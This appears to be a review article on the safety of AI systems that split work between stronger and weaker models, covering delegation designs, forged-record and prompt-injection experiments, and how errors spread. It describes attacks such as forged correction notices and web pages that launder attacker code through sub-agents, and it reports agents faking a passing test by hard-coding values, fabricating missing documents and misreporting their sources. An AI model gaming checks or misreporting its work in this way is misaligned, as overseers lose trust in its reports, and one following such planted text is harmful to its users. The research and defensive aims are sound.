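# Safety of systems that combine stronger and weaker AI models

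## Systems built from stronger and weaker models

Many commercial AI systems divide a job between models of unequal capability. For example, an employee might ask an assistant that answers questions about company files which supplier contracts allow a price rise without notice. A large language model identifies the relevant folders and writes instructions for a cheaper model, which reads the contracts and sends back half a page. The large model writes its answer from that half page and may never open a contract itself. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, markets its smallest model partly for this work. On its product page, *Claude Haiku 5.5*, it suggests that a larger model such as Opus plan the job and hand subtasks to Haiku.

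The weakness is that the large model has only the half page to go on if the cheaper model misreads a clause or a supplier has hidden a misleading sentence in a contract. Wang and Mannby (2026) tested such a system in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*. Claude Opus 5 gave the orders and Haiku 4.5 read the files, which included a forged record. Both models may have passed their own safety tests, but "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents," as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute.

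In this literature, an agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through tools such as file search, and observes the result. A component is one part of a larger system, made up of a model and its prompt, tools and permissions. A tier is all the components at the same capability level, so ten copies of one model reading ten folders are ten components in one tier. The orchestrator is the model that plans, hands out subtasks and combines the results. A sub-agent carries out one of those subtasks and reports back. Delegation is the handover of a subtask, including the written brief that tells the sub-agent what to do.

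A system can have sub-agents and still have only one tier. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a built-in sub-agent for exploring files. This sub-agent always ran on Haiku until version 2.1.198. Since then it has used the main conversation's model by default, though users can still set it to Haiku. The exception is when the main conversation runs on Fable, Anthropic's more expensive model, in which case the sub-agent uses Opus for most direct customers. Sub-agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also inherit the parent's model unless someone configures another, and OpenAI suggests the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra for reading large files. In an earlier 2026 version of the same guidance, OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex could pick a smaller model by itself. An experiment on "Claude Code with sub-agents" is therefore weak evidence about mixed tiers unless we know which model ran in each role.

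### Why builders mix models

AI providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, with separate rates for text that goes into a model and text that comes out. These are the standard rates that Anthropic's *Pricing* page and OpenAI listed in autumn 2026.

| Model | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 |
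| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 50.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Suppose the thirty contracts in the example run to 2,500 tokens each, or 75,000 in all. Reading them once costs 30 cents with Opus 5.5 and three quarters of a cent with Haiku 5.5. The comparison is rough, because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens; Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, found that the new Haiku uses about 1.25 times as many as its predecessor. Input also accounts for most of an agent's cost, since the agent sends its whole context back to the model at every step. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, cites telemetry showing that input makes up about 85% of the cost of a typical agent session. Discounts for repeated text reduce this cost, but Opus's rate for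 that text is still twenty times Haiku's.

Haiku costs five times as much per token when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, so a 100,000-token prompt costs 1 cent and a 110,000-token prompt costs 5.5 cents. This gives builders a reason to use several sub-agents with short contexts instead of one with a long context. Anthropic says that about 90% of requests to the previous Haiku were below that threshold, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model*.

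Measured savings are smaller than the difference in the models' prices, because the expensive model still plans and decides. In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) put GPT-6.1 Sol in charge and gave the searching and reading to Qwen3.8-27B, a small model running on a local graphics processor. On 694 search questions, the large model's cost fell to 41% of what it was when Sol worked alone, and the system got 663 right, the same number as Sol alone. On 50 long coding tasks, both setups solved 29, and the combined system reduced the cost per task from $2.11 to $0.70, or to about $0.81 with the small model priced at market rates.

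Roughly three fifths of that coding saving came from better organisation of a single-tier system, and the rest came from adding the second tier. Gu and Lin also wrote a short instruction telling the large model what to delegate and how to keep its own steps few. When they kept the instruction but ran the sub-agents on Sol too, cost fell to 60% of the original; using the small model for the sub-agents reduced it to 33%. The all-Sol version also solved 34 of the fifty tasks, against 29 for the mixed one. That gap could be chance, but it is some reason not to assume that the small model performs as well.

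Speed is the next reason, but a less dependable one. Small models answer quickly, and Anthropic recommends Haiku for voice agents and live support. But adding a small model to a large one can slow the job down. In Gu and Lin's tests, the median long coding task took 38 minutes with delegation and 25 without, mainly because of the local hardware. For builders who want speed above all, Anthropic sells a mode of Opus 5.5 with up to 2.5 times the output speed at twice the price.

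Some models also have to run on local hardware. The smallest model Gu and Lin used, MiniCPM5-2B, fits on a laptop, and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen needs a workstation. A local model keeps working when the network drops, which matters much more for a moving robot than for a contract search. It can also keep private files on site, so that only the sub-agent's report reaches the large model's provider. This protection is partial because reports quote their sources, and because in Gu and Lin's coding tests the large model still read the code itself about as often as when it worked alone.

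### Five arrangements

Developers combine stronger and weaker models in several ways, and the safety of each arrangement depends on which component makes decisions, which takes actions, and which receives the original evidence.

A *router* looks at each incoming request and sends the whole request to one model. Only that model works through the evidence and acts, and in the basic design no second model reviews its answer. The router is often small, and Anthropic advertises Haiku for routing, among other uses.

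In a *cascade*, the small model tries every request first. The system then tests its answer, for example by checking a confidence score, and calls the larger model only if the answer fails. A wrong answer with a high confidence score can pass the test and go straight to the user, so a cascade's error rate depends on the test as well as on the two models.

In an *orchestrator with sub-agents* system, the large model works on the task from start to finish. It makes the decisions, while the sub-agents act and see the evidence. The orchestrator sees their reports and anything it chooses to open itself. As a safeguard, Gu and Lin's search system also uses ordinary software to check whether each quoted line appears in its cited document and record the result. Builders have a practical reason to make the stronger model the orchestrator. *The Harness Effect* (2026) reports tests of six models in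 which the two strongest scored 0.86 and 0.85 for reliable delegation, while the fast, cheap ones scored between 0.42 and 0.45.

Robotics systems usually put a *planner above a controller*. The planner is a large vision-language model, called an embodied reasoning model, that uses images of the scene to pick the next step. The controller carries out that step. It is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics pairs models in this way. Both models receive images of the scene, but the controller's are more recent, and it has to act on them many times a second, usually without waiting for the planner to approve each movement.

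In a *worker with a checker*, one model produces work and another decides whether to accept it. Checkers vary greatly in what they see. Mane has a large model review code from a small local one and shows it the change and the specification, but not the session that produced them, because a reviewer that rereads everything saves no money. The checker can also be the smaller model. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe (typically a very small classifier) reads Claude Opus 5's internal activations on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, whose verdict can trigger a fallback (a switch to another model or behaviour).

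Real products combine these. A router can send a request to an orchestrator whose sub-agents each work under a checker.

### Capability, safe behaviour and authority

When people call a model "strong" or "trusted", they often treat at least three qualities as one: capability, safe behaviour and authority. Capability is how well the model does its task. Safe behaviour is whether it avoids causing harm while doing the task, including when someone is trying to make it cause harm. Authority is what the model is allowed to do or decide, and it comes mostly from the software around the model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this software the harness in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. The harness runs the agent's loop, turns the model's output into actions, and can pause the loop at set points until a person approves.

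A sub-agent can have much more authority than its ability justifies, as MiniCPM5-2B did in tests by Gu and Lin. Working alone, it solved none of 30 long coding tasks. As a sub-agent, it had the standard tools and worked on the same copy of the code as the large model, and it edited source files in 9 of 50 tasks. The pair solved 30 tasks, compared with 29 for the large model alone. But the safeguard was a written instruction that kept the main coding with the large model, and without it the same pair solved only 22.

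Such mismatches arise easily because sub-agents tend to inherit their parent's permissions. Anthropic documents that Claude Code's built-in sub-agents inherit the permission rules of the main conversation, and this holds whichever model they run on. Most have a restricted set of tools, and the file explorer can only read, but switching the sub-agents to Haiku to save money does not restrict them further. Under the orchestration rules printed in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, a sub-agent also gets its parent's tools and workspace permissions unless a configuration file overrides them. By contrast, the orchestrator in the mathematical proof system of *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) chooses a model tier for each task and separately sets which files the sub-agent may read and which it may edit.

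High capability doesn't guarantee safe behaviour either. GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger of the two models that Wang and Mannby ran in Codex, accepted one type of forged correction notice in 172 of 180 runs when it read the files itself, without a weaker model involved. Capability and safety can also improve together. Anthropic reports that Haiku 5.5 beats Haiku 4.5 on its capability benchmarks. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Its Fastest Model, At 75% Lower Cost* (2026), Anthropic also reports that the newer model is less willing to help with harmful tasks. A builder needs separate measurements of capability and safety.

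### Three ways a component can act unsafely

The same harmful output can have quite different causes, and the remedies differ too.

The first cause is honest error, where a component gets something wrong but nobody intends the bad result. Mane describes a step, "update the config to match", that looked mechanical but required a choice between two values. The cheap model picks one, and every later step relies on it. A more capable model helps, and so does a check against the source.

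To manipulate a component, an outsider must be able to put text where the component will read it. Planting text to change what a model does is usually called prompt injection. Mane planted a harmless instruction in a project's README file, and his local model followed it 16 times out of 20. A forged document that looks like an ordinary record can also manipulate a model, even if it contains no instructions. A stronger model may resist better, but the result for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that it isn't safe to rely on that alone. Limits on what the component can reach and change still hold after a successful attack.

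In the third case, the person giving the instructions asks for something harmful, such as a working exploit for someone else's server, and the component complies. It understands the task well enough, and nobody has tampered with its reading. More capability makes this kind of failure worse. The defence is refusal, but the components of a mixed system may refuse different things. The Free Press Journal reports that Haiku 5.5's cybersecurity safeguards allow more defensive work than Sonnet 5.5's but still block penetration testing. A sub-agent also sees only its brief, which may leave out the purpose that would have led it to refuse.

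These labels apply to individual components, and one incident can involve more than one label. If a planted sentence misleads the sub-agent that reads the contracts, and the orchestrator repeats the false report without detecting the error, the sub-agent has been manipulated and the orchestrator has made an honest error. Training the orchestrator to refuse harmful requests would not prevent either failure.

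Some behaviour fits the scheme badly. Mane gave his local agent a task for which the correct outcome was a failing test. In 10 of 13 configurations, the agent made the test pass by hard-coding the expected value. This was one engineer's trial on one model family, so the rate is weak evidence about other systems. No outsider interfered and nobody asked for anything harmful, but a faked pass is hard to call honest. Reid and O'Callaghan's 2025 guide concentrates on unreliability and mostly sets aside strategic deception, on the grounds that most risk to organisations then came from models that were not capable enough. For a builder, the faked pass is closest to an error, because the remedy is the one Mane adopted, which is to let no component review its own work.

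## Is a system only as safe as its weakest model?

Wang and Mannby end the discussion of their results with a general rule: "An agentic system is only as safe as its weakest link." This could mean that the system fails exactly as often as the component that fails most, or that it fails at least that often, whatever the other components do. A builder deciding whether to pay for a check on the weakest model's work needs to know whether the second reading is true, because if it is, no check could bring the system's failure rate below that model's own.

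### The arithmetic

Suppose a system has three components that all take part in every task, and a failure by any of them spoils the result. If they fail independently of one another, the system succeeds only when all three do, so its failure probability is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the components' own failure probabilities. Two strong components that fail 1% of the time and a weak one that fails 10% of the time give 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90, or 11.8%. The system is worse than its weakest component.

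With these numbers, whether the failures are independent hardly affects the total failure rate. The rate is 10% if the strong components fail only on tasks where the weak one also fails, and 12% if no two failures coincide. The equation is exact only in the first case.

The number of components can matter more than the weakest one. Consider a system in which thirty sub-agents, all running on the same model, each read one supplier contract. If each independently misreads 1% of the time and one misreading spoils the answer, the system fails 26% of the time, even though it has no weaker model to replace.

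The rule is more useful as advice about where to focus effort. In the three-component system, making both strong components perfect reduces the failure rate only from 11.8% to 10%, while halving the weak component's failures reduces it to 6.9%.

The limit no longer holds once something catches errors. If a reviewer catches 80% of the weak component's failures, the rate of uncaught failures from that component drops from 10% to 2%, and the system's total failure rate falls to 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 4%. Catching just over 18% of them would bring the total below 10%. This assumes that the reviewer has a fair chance of catching the failure in every case. A reviewer with the same blind spots as the reader (a common-cause failure) would catch fewer.

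Giving each component a single failure rate is also a simplification, because the rate depends on the input, which an attacker can choose. In Wang and Mannby's tests, Opus 5 accepted one kind of forged document once in 180 runs and another kind 31 times.

A system can fail even when one of its components has noticed the danger. In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) gave the same harmful request to systems built with two frameworks, Magentic and LangGraph. The Magentic orchestrator recognised the malicious intent, but a sub-agent with only part of the context carried out the task anyway. The LangGraph orchestrator missed the intent, and when one sub-agent refused, the orchestrator passed the task to another, which completed it. Arora and colleagues therefore use "weak link" for a point in the design, such as a warning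 that doesn't stop the run. A list of component failure rates would not reveal such a weak link.

### A forged record in a store of files

Wang and Mannby's November 2026 workshop paper tests the rule on one kind of failure, believing a forged document. They wrote 180 short items about invented people and places. In one, Kessa Lorn designed the Velra compact, Kessa Cole surveyed a nearby road, and the question is who designed the compact. A model can't answer from memory because the facts are fictional, and it can't answer by picking the only name because both names appear in the text.

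The models had to find each answer in a store of files. The basic store held twelve genuine records and one forged file, and the genuine record of the disputed fact always stayed in place. Every forgery had two flaws that a careful reader could notice: it was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked the accession line (a catalogue entry) found in every genuine record. The main forgeries were:

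- *correction*, a notice that someone had amended the earlier record;
- *gloss*, a note signed by a senior archivist, claiming that earlier readers had misread the record;
- *volume*, several later sources that repeat the false reading;
- *stacked*, all of these together, as five documents in a store of 35 files.

Wang and Mannby also tried a planted instruction addressed to automated readers, and the correction notice without its two flaws. They counted a run as a failure if an agent that answered correctly from a clean store gave the forged answer when the store contained the forgery. The models resisted the planted instruction everywhere it was tried.

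They used three harnesses. In Claude Code, they made Opus 5 the orchestrator and Haiku 4.5 the reader, and removed Opus's file tools so that it could only delegate. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol directed the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra. Codex has no setting that forces delegation, so they instructed Sol to delegate and checked each trial. The third was a reference harness of about 200 lines that they wrote themselves, which let them see and change its internals. The table gives failures out of 180 unless it shows another total, and a dash marks a combination they did not run.

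| Harness | Forgery | Strong model alone | Weak model alone | Strong model delegating to weak | Strong model delegating to its own tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | gloss | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code | stacked | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code | correction | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Claude Code | correction without flaws | 175 | – | 173 | – |
| Codex | gloss | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex | volume | 0 | – | 0 | – |
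| Codex | stacked | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex | correction | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex | correction without flaws | 180 | – | 180 | – |
| Reference | stacked | 27 | – | 149 | – |
| Reference | volume | 0 of 540 | – | 553 of 900 | 11 of 540 |

In eight of the eleven rows, delegating to the weaker model produced significantly more failures than having the strong model read alone. Smaller repeats of the stacked attack showed the same pattern in an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive. The strong model reading alone made no errors in 59 runs across the three, while the delegating system failed in 8, 10 and 14 of 20 runs, respectively.

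But the system also did better than its weakest component in all three rows where Wang and Mannby measured the weak model alone. With the gloss forgery, the difference is small. With the stacked forgery, Haiku failed on 76% of the items by itself and on only 42% when it read for Opus, which contradicts the rule whether it means that a system is exactly as safe as its weakest model or at most as safe. The abstract's claim that the system's safety "lands near the weak reader's" fits the gloss results much better than the stacked ones.

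Opus had no file tools in these runs, so it could not have corrected Haiku by opening the record. Perhaps some of Haiku's reports contained enough detail for Opus to doubt the forgery. Haiku may also have read more carefully when following Opus's brief than when choosing between two names. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

The system also tended to fail on different items from the weak reader. Under the stacked attack, it failed on 57 of the 136 items (42%) that had fooled Haiku working alone and on 18 of the 44 (41%) that had not, so Haiku's own result on an item did not help predict the system's. The overlap was somewhat larger with the gloss forgery, but it was larger than chance would explain only in Codex, where the system failed on 20 of the 58 items (34%) that had fooled Terra working alone and on 24 of the other 122 (20%).

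Some of these differences are noise. Wang and Mannby measured the same fact twice in 3,652 cases, and the two runs disagreed 13% of the time, so they warn that every rate in the table is an estimate. The difference between 20 and 22 is too small to be meaningful, but the difference between 1 and 75 is far too large to be noise. A builder who tried to list the documents that fool a cheap model and screen them out would find that the list changes from run to run.

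### Weak reader or lossy hand-off

Delegation changes which model reads the files, adds a hand-off, and changes the question the reader receives. Wang and Mannby used several controls to separate these effects. In the first, the strong model delegated to the weak one over a store with no forgery, and neither product made an error in 180 runs. In the second, the reader came from the same tier as the orchestrator, and failures nearly disappeared (last column of the table).

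The remaining control dealt with the brief. An orchestrator usually asks its sub-agent to summarise what the store contains, while a model working alone has to choose between two names. Wang and Mannby therefore gave the sub-agent the direct question word for word, which they could do only in their own harness. They explain the reason for this control but don't report its failure rate. The same-tier runs provide some of the missing evidence, because strong readers also worked from improvised briefs and almost never failed, but a vague brief might still hurt a weak reader more than a strong one.

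They conclude from these controls that the cause is "weakness in the model, not merely delegation." The evidence for this is good for forged records that a strong model can detect. They also report that failures rise steadily as the sub-agent gets weaker, but the evidence for that is thinner. With Opus 4.6 as orchestrator, the system failed 98 times with gpt-4o-mini as the sub-agent, 118 times with GPT-3.5-turbo and 148 times with gpt-oss-20b. But gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model that OpenAI released more than two years after GPT-3.5-turbo, and the paper's table gives no separate capability score to show that it is the weakest of the three.

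Delegation can lower accuracy even when no weaker model is involved. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with web search against an orchestrator that had to send its searches through sub-agents running on the same model. It tested four models on facts such as the publication years of five books. On facts from before the models' training cutoff, both arrangements were 77% accurate. On newer facts, the single agent scored 75% and the delegating system 66%, or 64% when the orchestrator could choose to answer from memory. GPT-5 did worst, with its accuracy on economic growth figures for 2025 falling from 89% to 35% when it had to delegate.

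Many of these errors began with the orchestrator. When one had to find the release year of a book called *The Calamity Club*, it told the sub-agent to look for a film. Another rejected a sub-agent's correct date because it had memorized a different one. Stojanovska and colleagues measured accuracy with no attacker involved, so their results don't contradict Wang and Mannby's clean-store control. That control used invented facts, so the orchestrator had no outdated information about them to add to the brief. The arithmetic above needs a failure probability for the hand-off as well as for each component.

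Wang and Mannby also found a risk in the hand-off. They gave models the same false report, word for word, in two ways. The models adopted it in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it arrived as the result of a sub-agent's work, and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it arrived as a message from a peer. Other researchers have studied how an attacker's text gains credibility by passing through a sub-agent, which they call laundering.

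Claude Code exposes the text that passes between the models, so Wang and Mannby could check whether each of Haiku's reports mentioned that the forged file lacked a proper origin. Only 96 of the 180 reports did. Opus accepted the false claim in 21 of those 96 cases, and in 54 of the 84 where the report left the warning out. When Opus opened the stacked files itself, it pointed out the problem in all 180 runs and accepted the false claim once.

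Better reports would therefore solve only part of the problem. If every report had included the warning and Opus had failed at the lower rate seen with such reports, the system would have failed about 39 times in 180, compared with once when Opus read the files. Even that estimate assumes that the missing warning caused the extra failures, when it may only have accompanied them. With the gloss forgery, the system failed 13% of the time when reports omitted the warning and 7% when they included it, a difference that could be due to chance.

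### Contact with the evidence

Across their experiments, Wang and Mannby found that the best predictor of failure was whether the model making the decision could see the original record when it decided. They call this "contact with the evidence".

Their clearest test used a chain of three models, with prompts in place of real files. An attacker model persuaded a worker model to accept a wrong answer. The worker then wrote a report for an aggregator, which saw neither the argument nor the source. Opus 5, Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 2.5 Flash each served as the aggregator in turn. When the attacker had fooled the worker, the aggregator repeated the error in 751 of 757 trials. When the aggregator also received the source, it made no errors in 780 trials, although the attacker fooled the workers as often as before.

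An aggregator that must pick one of two names with only a false report to go on cannot tell which is right, which makes the figure of 751 out of 757 less surprising. The comparison with the 780 correct answers is more useful because the models and the attack were the same and only access to the source changed. With the source, Gemini 2.5 Flash did as well as Opus 5, even though in another test it changed its answer 43% of the time when a peer simply contradicted it.

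A related test on thirteen models gave a similar result. In each trial, a supposed expert argued for the wrong answer and cited support for it. With the source hidden, Haiku 4.5 accepted the wrong answer on 112 of 180 items, and the small Llama-3.1-8B accepted it on all 180. With the source in view, twelve of the models, including these two, never accepted the wrong answer, while GPT-3.5-turbo accepted it on half the items.

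The source was genuine in both of these tests. Reading the evidence directly helps much less when some of it is forged. In the file-store experiments, Haiku working alone could open both the true record and the stacked forgeries, and it still failed on 136 items. Sol had the same access and failed on 172 items with the correction notice. Seeing the source protects a model from false reports about it, but the model still has to notice when the source itself is false.

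Wang and Mannby suspect that delegation also removes the occasion to check. In Claude Code, Opus took an average of 6.3 tool-using turns when it read the stacked store and 3.2 when it delegated. They rightly present this as a hypothesis. The drop in turns proves little, because Opus had lost its file tools when it delegated and could not have opened a record anyway. Better support is that the attack did not carry over to a code repository, where a single search command is enough to check a claim.

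Three defences reduced failures in a working harness, where the undefended system failed in 15 of 40 runs. Requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced failures to 3 of 40, and telling the checker only that the store might be unreliable reduced them to 1 of 40. When the orchestrator was instructed to read the record itself, no runs failed. With so few runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 20% for the quoting rule and from below 1% to 13% for the warning, so the results don't show which is better. The warning may also lead the checker to reject some genuine corrections in a real archive. These trials could not test for that because every correction in the store was forged.

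Requiring an agent to quote its sources helps only if the quotations come from the real documents. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that could not open the document they needed, switched to another local file without saying so, and presented its numbers as coming from the requested document. In the worst cases, an agent wrote the missing document itself, saved it under the expected filename, and then analysed it. A quotation from such a file would look correct to an orchestrator that saw only the report. The checking step has to fetch the original independently, as the software in Gu and Lin's search system does.

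### How far the result reaches

Wang and Mannby forced their systems to delegate. In Claude Code, the main model normally keeps its file tools and can open a suspicious record itself. When they told it to do so, the failures stopped, but nobody has measured how often it would check without being told. The failure rates for forced delegation are therefore best treated as the rates for a main model that never checks.

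The combination of models that Wang and Mannby tested is also no longer the default, although their paper describes the weaker reader as the one that "each product spawns by default." Anthropic (2026) stopped running Claude Code's file explorer on Haiku in the week of 29 June, about two months before Wang and Mannby consulted the product's documentation. In June, OpenAI stated that Codex would start sub-agents only on explicit request. By September, it also allowed a project's instruction file to trigger them.

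A mixed system is still easy to create, sometimes without anyone intending it. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the main model can choose a different model each time it starts a sub-agent. Sub-agents can also start sub-agents, which inherit their immediate parent's model. If Opus starts a reviewer on Haiku and the reviewer starts a file explorer, the explorer also runs on Haiku.

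The forgeries limit the result more than the product settings do. Wang and Mannby designed them so that only a careful reader would detect them, so the experiment concentrates on documents where a strong reader has an advantage. When they removed the two flaws from the correction notice, Opus working alone failed on 175 of 180 items and Sol on all 180, and delegation made no difference. A forger who could copy the archive's format would therefore fool both tiers.

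Some flawed forgeries also fooled the strong models. The paper reports that strong orchestrators reading for themselves made "only two harmful revisions in 1,080 direct trials", but that count includes only rows in which they almost never failed. Across all the flawed forgeries, the strong models failed in 331 of 1,980 direct trials, or 17%. Most of those failures came from Sol. The 17% is not an estimate of real-world risk either, because it depends on which forgeries the researchers chose. Still, the failures show that a strong reader does not reliably protect against forged records.

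Which model is weakest can depend on what "weak" means. In a simulated comparison of 18 models, Wang and Mannby measured how often each gave up a correct answer because of a forged document, and how often because a peer simply asserted the opposite. Models that gave in more often to forged documents tended to give in less often to peers, with a rank correlation of −0.76 between the two measures.

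| Model | Misled by a forged document | Misled by a peer's assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 53% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 51% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 13% |

In the middle column, Opus 5 is the weak component and Haiku 4.5 the strong one, the reverse of their order in the file store. The most likely reason is that Opus could look for the genuine record in the file store and compare it with the forgery, whereas the simulated models had no files to search. A model that has learned to trust documents over opinions will resist a peer's unsupported claim but follow a false document. Whatever the reason, a builder can't identify the weakest component from a capability ranking or a price list, since which one is weakest depends on the attack and on what each component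 can look up.

### The version that holds up

A narrower claim holds despite these objections. If only one component reads a source and nothing later in the system goes back to it, the system's resistance to a misleading document depends largely on that component, and a more capable orchestrator only partly compensates for a weak reader.

Judging roughly from the table, delegation added between about half and nine tenths of the gap in failures between the reader and the orchestrator. With the gloss forgery in Claude Code, Haiku alone failed on 21 more items than Opus alone, and delegation added 19 failures, or 90% of that gap. In Codex, delegation added 44 failures against a gap of 58, or 76%. With the stacked forgery, it added 74 against a gap of 135, or 55%. These are only three measurements of two products, all with forgeries that the orchestrator could detect. Where the orchestrator would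 have accepted the forgery anyway, there was little or no gap for delegation to add.

The claim covers weak readers, not weak components in general. In all the file-store experiments, the weaker model read the files, so none of them tested a weak orchestrator directing a strong reader. Stojanovska and colleagues' results suggest that an orchestrator can spoil a search by writing a bad brief, even when the sub-agent is equally capable.

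For the system that reads supplier contracts, the orchestrator's own score on forged documents is therefore weak evidence of safety. A more informative test is to plant a misleading clause of the kind a supplier could write, let the weaker model read it under its usual brief, and check the final answer. Testers can repeat this with the orchestrator opening the cited clause before it answers, which adds only one clause to its reading.

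## How a component's error spreads through the system

Suppose one of the thirty supplier contracts allows a price rise without notice only when fuel costs go up. The sub-agent reading it misses the condition. It also finds that the contract refers to an annex that isn't in the folder, but it leaves this out of its report and lists the contract as one that allows price rises without notice. The orchestrator copies that into its answer, and a later step uses the answer to draft a letter to the supplier.

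The sub-agent had the best chance of catching the mistake, because it had the contract open. The next chance was its report, but sub-agents often leave their doubts out of reports. Nearly half of the reports in Wang and Mannby's file-store experiment left out the warning sign in the forged file. In several tests in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025), a coding agent recognised a piece of code as malicious and wrote warnings inside it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code.

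The form of a sub-agent's report makes its errors harder to question. An orchestrator typically calls a sub-agent the same way it calls a search tool, and the report comes back looking like any other tool result. But the report is a claim about what the files contain, rather than the contents that a file search would return. The models Wang and Mannby tested accepted the same false report almost twice as often when it came back as a sub-agent's result as when it came from a peer.

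A model that follows instructions well may be especially exposed to other agents' errors. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, summarises MAS-FIRE, a study that deliberately introduced faults into multi-agent systems. When the fault was an order to accept another agent's instructions unconditionally, GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness and DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model on most benchmarks, scored 70.6%. Meiklejohn attributes the gap to GPT-5 being better at following instructions, including bad ones. Because the agents were ordered to trust, the scores are weak evidence of how much either model trusts a report without such an order.

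Later steps then repeat the error. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a false statement in the first agent's standing instructions and tracked the share of agents that had adopted it. In chains, where each agent passes its work to the next, the share rose one step at a time. Their model also allows for repeated exposure. If an agent meets the error several times, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the chances that each exposure persuades it, the chance that it adopts the error is

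1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)…

If a component has a 30% chance of picking up an error at each exposure, three exposures raise the chance to 66%. In the contracts example, the orchestrator's notes, its summary and the draft letter might all repeat the misreading. A component that reads all three would find that they agree, even though the misreading came from one sub-agent. The experiment planted its error in standing instructions, which agents are supposed to follow, so that error was unusually likely to spread. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how errors spread than of how often ordinary mistakes spread that way.

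Records of failures suggest that poor checking is a bigger problem than withheld information. Cemri and colleagues (2025) classified failures in about 1,600 runs of seven multi-agent frameworks. Meiklejohn reports that withheld information made up 0.85% of the failures, while stopping too early, not checking and checking wrongly together made up 23.5%. The 0.85% figure is probably too low, because someone reading a log can spot a withheld doubt only if the agent wrote it down somewhere.

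### Laundering

An attacker can exploit the trust that an orchestrator places in its sub-agents. Triedman and colleagues describe how a sub-agent can launder an attacker's request. The sub-agent takes in text from an untrusted page or file, and the orchestrator receives it as the output of a trusted component. Computer security researchers have long called this weakness the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

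The text planted in the page imitates the status information that sub-agents send to the orchestrator along with the content they were asked for. The orchestrator uses this information, which includes error messages and progress updates, to decide what to do next and which agent should do it. The attack can therefore do damage even if the sub-agent that reads the page isn't allowed to run code, because the orchestrator can pass the job to another component that is.

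Triedman and colleagues tested this on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with two OpenAI and two Google models from 2024. The user asked for something harmless, such as the contents of a web page, and the attack counted as successful if the system tried to run the attacker's code. They ran each variation ten times. In their main result, a malicious web page succeeded in an average of 45% to 64% of runs, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator. These averages don't match the success rates they report for each model, which average 49% to 77%.

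The two OpenAI models were much safer when a user directly asked them to run the malicious code. GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it, and GPT-4o-mini ran it 6% of the time. In the web-page attack, systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of trials. Testing GPT-4o's refusals of direct requests would therefore have been a misleading measure of those systems' safety. The two Google models never refused the direct request and ran the code about 40% of the time. Older prompt-injection templates almost never worked.

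The rates are out of date. All four models are more than a year old, and the newer models that Wang and Mannby tested resisted planted instructions in every setting they tried. But those newer models still gave a false report more credence when it came from a sub-agent, and laundering relies on that added credence.

### How structure changes the spread

The connections between components determine how many chances there are to stop an error. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) contains a theorem about an orchestrator that sees every report and catches a share d of the errors. If each of n workers errs independently with probability p, each worker's chance of an uncaught error falls to p(1 − d), and the system's failure rate is at most np(1 − d). For the thirty contract readers that each err 1% of the time, an orchestrator that catches 80% of errors would reduce the failure rate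 from 26% to just under 6%.

Reaching 80% is difficult if each sub-agent reads a different contract. In the theorem, the orchestrator catches errors by noticing inconsistencies between the sub-agents' outputs, but a misreading of one contract may not conflict with any other report. To catch such errors, the builder would have to give some contracts to two sub-agents or have the orchestrator read the originals.

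Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared structures experimentally. Their main experiment tested 260 configurations across nine models and six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair. All agents within a configuration ran on the same model. They report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and that central coordination reduces this to 4.4 times. Other work, including *Biological Motifs*, has repeated these figures, which are easy to misread.

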